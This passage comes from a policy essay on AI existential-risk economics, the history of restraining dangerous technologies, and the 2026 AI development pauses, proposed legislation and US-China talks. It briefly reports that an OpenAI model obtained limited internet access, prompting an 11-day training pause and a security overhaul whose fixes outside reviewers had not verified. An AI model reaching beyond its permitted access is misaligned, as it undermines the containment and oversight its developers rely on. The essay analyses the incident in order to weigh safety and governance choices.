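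Jones's results take into account the possibility that safety spending works badly. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh reports that some of Jones's calculations justify spending 1% of GDP a year even when giving no weight to future generations. Jones's main calculation on that assumption puts the figure above 8%. For comparison, Jones notes that limiting deaths from COVID-19 cost about 4% of GDP.

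These figures are a strong argument that AI safety deserves much more money than it gets, because they don't depend on caring about people in the distant future. They are less useful for deciding exactly how much to spend, because nobody has measured how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk.

### When to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers when people should want AI far beyond human ability to be built, if they care about their own lives. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die of ageing or disease unless medicine improves enormously. If people can expect to live 40 more years without such AI and 1,400 more if they survive its creation, building it increases their life expectancy unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing them.

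It may still be better to delay AI, even though about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year and would miss the benefits. If AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by at least 0.6 percentage points. If safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait about eight years, until the risk is around 3%. If research removes only 2% of the remaining risk each year, it is best not to wait.

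Bostrom thinks the best plan in many cases is to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it, when researchers can work on the actual system. He deliberately leaves out future generations. If they count equally, a delay of a few decades matters very little compared with millions of years of human life, and waiting is worthwhile as long as it keeps reducing the risk.

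*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how a regulator might limit both risk and delay without knowing how productive safety research is. Developing AI more slowly along the same path only adds state risk, which builds up over time from the AI already in use, so a delay helps only if researchers use it to make later models safer.

In Gan's scenario, safety research must cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings, to keep it under a limit of roughly 1% a month. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a laboratory's computing power, so the work takes at least 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, including a year of permitted delay, so it can meet both the hazard limit and the time limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

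The laboratory can work only on safety at first and then develop AI at the usual speed. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts developing AI a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow the original schedule, instead of half. It can use much of the rest for safety. If research is only just productive enough for this plan, the risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose about 13% of the value of AI services over five years. As in Gan's model of the race, the 75% is an assumption, so the comparison is more useful for deciding how to use a delay than for predicting the risk.

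### One planner, smooth risks and guessed numbers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner get their most optimistic results by assuming that one planner chooses the best policy for everyone. Jones's work on spending suggests that no such planner exists. In many of his calculations, even a selfish planner would spend at least 1% of GDP on AI safety, whereas Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, about a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure far understates safety spending, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and precautions taken for other reasons. But actual spending would have to be thousands of times higher than Ord's estimate to reach 1% of world output.

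Economic growth may not lead societies to do enough to prevent catastrophe. Leigh argues that the people with the most to lose from extinction haven't been born and can't vote, and that each country gains by leaving others to pay for prevention. Competition between companies adds to the problem. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. If the industry is large enough, companies keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value for them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make acceleration more dangerous, and they don't oppose regulating risky technologies. They expect growth to lead people to regulate these technologies sooner.

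The models also assume that risk changes smoothly, while a black ball would raise it suddenly. The general growth rate would then matter much less than whether people already had a defence. Smooth change also provides some warning, because the planner sees the danger rising and has time to respond.

Most of the numbers in these models are guesses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters that determine risk partly to match an often-cited hazard rate of 0.1% a year and partly to make their graph clear. In their simulation, the chance of long-term survival is 65%. It would fall to about 1% if every future hazard rate were ten times as high, and rise to about 96% if every rate were a tenth as high.

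The most important unknown is how steeply transition risk rises with speed. Researchers could learn more about it by comparing accident rates per experiment in fast-growing and slow-growing laboratories. A higher rate in the fast-growing ones would suggest that growing faster adds risk. Minor accidents may not be a good guide to catastrophic ones, but they are common enough to measure.

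## Whether people can restrain a technology on purpose

If cost, difficulty and defences don't limit a dangerous technology, people have to restrain it on purpose. Von Neumann expected them to fail, and many people who build AI today agree with him.

### The claim that technology is inevitable

In 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that if the "technological Singularity", in which machines far surpass human intelligence, "can happen, it will". In the passage, which Noahpinion quotes, he argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He thought advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that banning them only ensures that someone else gets them first.

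Bostrom's more careful *technological completion conjecture* is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify when or in what order, so it is compatible with centuries of delay and with people developing a defence before the weapon it stops.

Mechanize, a company that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded to automate all work, claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. It concludes that people can only choose between hastening automation and waiting for others to automate. As evidence, it points out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, money, the number zero and professional armies, despite having been separated for over 10,000 years.

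In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts. The Romans made excellent concrete that nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years afterward. Governments paid for solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal. Even modern AI owes much to choices that were not the most profitable at the time, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models.

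These examples are good evidence against a fixed order, but they don't answer Vinge. The Aztecs could go without carts because nobody nearby had any, whereas today one country's invention can spread to all the others. Mechanize's examples are weak evidence of what happens when people try to prevent a technology, because the Aztecs and the Spanish both wanted the irrigation they developed.

Drago objects that belief in inevitability lets people who build harmful technology feel blameless. He also notes that Mechanize is recruiting, which it would hardly need to do if the outcome were certain. The recruiting argument is weak, because a company may want to profit from something that would happen anyway. The argument about blame is better, because a company that joins a race can add to the danger even if the race would have gone on without it, as in the game with two developers.

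### Nuclear and biological weapons

Mechanize regards nuclear weapons as the real test of restraint, because they have no substitute. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, although about thirty have explored the option. Sweden abandoned its programme, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and received help with civil nuclear power. International inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium. The superpowers also protected many of their allies, so those allies had less need for their own bombs. This system has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century, but it has gaps. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in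 Iraq, although they had been visiting the country's declared sites for years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Mechanize is right that the countries that most wanted nuclear weapons usually got them. But Kennedy feared that as many as twenty-five countries would have them, and only nine do. That difference matters because any owner could start a war. Limiting a weapon to nine owners would be much less reassuring if a single reckless owner could use it to end civilization.

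Restraint failed badly with biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and an international convention banning their development and possession came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the convention, but at about the same time it greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the Soviet government blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

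The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Inspections would be difficult because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Negotiators tried for years to add a system of checks, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Most countries seem to have complied, though a country that cheated in secret would look the same. Those that did comply may have done so because germs are unpredictable weapons that can infect the attacker's own side.

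### Chemicals, cloning and mirror life

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, is the clearest success. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. A few large companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Anyone with the right instruments can also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

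No one is known to have cloned a human being in the nearly thirty years since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Many countries ban human cloning, but no binding worldwide treaty does. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor who accepted such odds with human pregnancies would face disgrace and probably prison. Few people want a clone badly enough to take part. The technical barrier has fallen since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2017, so preventing human cloning now depends more on restraint.

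Germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children can inherit, has been harder to prevent. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make an edited baby until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but raised no public alarm. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and nobody has since confirmed a similar case outside his project. The technique needs only a small team and ordinary fertility equipment, and parents who fear passing on a disease have a strong reason to want it.

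Scientists called for restraint on mirror life before anyone could make it. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape immune systems, which recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and it could spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating such bacteria. Some then gave up that research.

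The scientists' agreement not to make mirror bacteria is evidence that researchers don't always pursue whatever is possible. But the agreement is only two years old, and the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They also gave up little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules for medicine without making a living cell.

### What made restraint work

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022) that people often turn down valuable technologies or delay them for decades. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Grace also questioned whether AI developers are trapped in a race, since a developer who expects the winner's AI to kill everyone gains nothing by winning.

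Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful technologies nearly always spread. The Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press for centuries and English workers smashed textile machines, but both technologies spread. He thinks nuclear weapons are a partial exception, largely because they are difficult and expensive to build. He still wants governments to contain AI, partly by using bottlenecks such as chip production to buy time.

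Much of the disagreement between Grace and Suleyman comes from how they define success. Grace counts a thirty-year delay as a success, while Suleyman counts restraint as a failure if the technology eventually spreads. For AI, such a delay could be very valuable if people used it well, so Grace's definition is more useful for deciding what to do next. Suleyman's is more useful for judging whether restraint can last forever.

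Four conditions help explain the six cases. Restraint is easier when others can see the activity, when few suppliers control something essential, when outsiders can verify compliance, and when people give up little by complying.

| Case | Visible | Few suppliers | Outside checks | Little to give up | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly | Yes | Yes, with gaps | No | Nine owners |
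| Biological weapons | No | No | No | For most states | Large secret violation |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with substitutes | Almost eliminated |
| Human cloning | Partly | No | No | Yes | No confirmed case |
| Germline editing | Partly | No | No | Less so | One known breach |
| Mirror life | Partly | Few able laboratories | No | Yes | No case, but hardly tested |

Six cases are too few to tell how much each condition matters. But people seem able to restrain a technology without inspectors when they don't much want it. Restraining one they do want, such as nuclear weapons, has required scarce materials, inspections and constant pressure from powerful states, and the restraint has still been incomplete.

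The consequences of a breach also differ. He Jiankui's experiment weakened the restraint on germline editing but didn't end it, and the Montreal Protocol survived illegal CFC-11 production. A ban on a black ball could not survive one serious breach, which is why Bostrom considered such intrusive surveillance.

### How AI compares

AI meets the first two conditions fairly well. The largest models need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. But an inspector who sees a data centre from outside can't tell whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers, whereas a plant that enriches uranium to weapons grade has few innocent uses.

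More efficient algorithms also weaken any limit based on computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, after four years a developer could train an equally capable model with 1/81 of the computing power. Once a developer publishes a model, or a thief steals it, anyone with enough chips can run a copy.

Outside checks on AI are still rudimentary, and restraint would mean giving up a great deal. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). AI therefore resembles nuclear weapons more than cloning, but it lacks the decades of inspection experience that exist for nuclear weapons.

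### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The race trap would lead us to expect this, since keeping a promise to stop hurts a company most when a rival is close behind.

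Opinion in the industry then moved the other way. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", for slowing AI enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed.

Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them got limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI stopped to repair a fault, not to limit how capable its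 models became. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found further weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

Anthropic's pause is a better example of restraint because no incident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

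Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, points out that Google had released four new models since mid-October. One company's pause therefore did not stop the race, much as Gan's model predicted.

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front of the AI race by saying that its good practices spread to other companies, partly because job candidates ask for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages other companies to race, and that it could set the same example from second place. He also considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

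Anthropic dropped its promise in February but paused anyway in November. The pause is to its credit, but it also shows how much voluntary restraint depends on what a few executives think at the time. Amodei wants a law because he thinks nothing else would make every company comply.

### Speed limits and ceilings

Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it as well as before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the most powerful models and could block dangerous ones, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The legislation would also limit the most capable models and the speed at which AI improves AI.

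Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to help build later ones for 60 to 90 days. Safety research would have a limited exemption, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to its own models. Amodei compares the speed limit to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safety methods improved. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* explains that companies would have to prove their safeguards before moving up to the next level. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently,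 so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI did not say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

Even companies that are willing to slow down may need the government's help, because a court might treat an agreement between competitors to do so as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

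Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win such rules. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, while AI regulation is now a prominent political issue. It is unclear who would bear the cost, because Amodei left regulators to decide how capable a model must be before the rules apply.

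### The accord and the talks with China

The American government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose a lenient one.

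Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, they are to set minimum standards for their controls, and they aim to have the board committees meet to review compliance. If they meet these dates, outsiders will know more about what happens inside AI companies, and any stricter rule would require that knowledge. But none of the commitments limits how fast AI advances or how capable it becomes.

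The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical but use different terms for the technology. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

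Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology only days earlier. In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Like Thiel, he seems to worry more about global control of AI than its absence.

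The warning channel has practical problems too. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

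A warning channel can come before agreements that restrain a technology, although it doesn't restrain anyone itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. Each could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory, for example by measuring radioactive fallout. By contrast, nobody can yet check from a distance what AI systems a company is training.

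### Whether slowing down only postpones the danger

In November Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion that even a successful slowdown would achieve little if an intelligence explosion is possible. If AI triggers one at a certain level of ability, slower progress will still reach that level. Halving the pace would move the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Smith thinks a sufficiently frightened world could slow AI progress, but he doesn't think it could halt it. He also expects that in an explosion AI would improve much faster than people could study it, so safety research would immediately fall behind.

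Smith's dates follow from simple arithmetic, but the conclusion that the extra years hardly matter also assumes that people would be no better prepared in 2037 than in 2032. Amodei rejects this assumption. He says, in the passages Mowshowitz quotes, that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

In Bostrom's example, the risk of extinction from AI starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year, so waiting five years would reduce it to about 6.6%. About 4% of the people now alive would die during the wait and miss any benefits AI brings, but the 13-point drop in risk would make the delay well worth it even for the present generation. If research cut the risk by only 2% a year, the risk would still be about 18% after five years, and the 2-point drop would be too small to make up for those deaths.

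The value of a delay therefore depends on how much researchers can learn before the most dangerous systems exist. Smith believes that a superintelligent AI would choose its own goals regardless of what people had done beforehand. Defenders of a slowdown can reply that the first systems to improve themselves will shape their successors, so how well people understand those first systems matters a great deal. Nobody has observed such a process, so there is no direct evidence for either view.

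Smith also concedes that slowing down might help safety research if AI progress stays steady. This matters because the data on Anthropic's models can't yet distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary one. A slowdown could be very useful if no explosion is coming, and if one is, it would mean a delay of only a few years by Smith's account.

Amodei's waiting period would also work differently from the slowdown Smith describes. It would do little to delay the start of an explosion, but it would limit its speed afterwards. If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, even if training took no time. With a 14-day wait, there could be about 26. Ord showed that growth can't run away to infinity unless the cycle time shrinks towards zero, and the law would keep it from shrinking that far. But companies could still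 make large gains within one generation by using their older models, and the law would not apply abroad.

For this reason, Smith's five years also depend on China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans halved their pace and the Chinese kept theirs, even a 12-month lead would disappear in two years, and Chinese companies would reach the threshold by about 2033 instead of 2037. The delay would be longer if Chinese progress relied heavily on copying American models, because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy.
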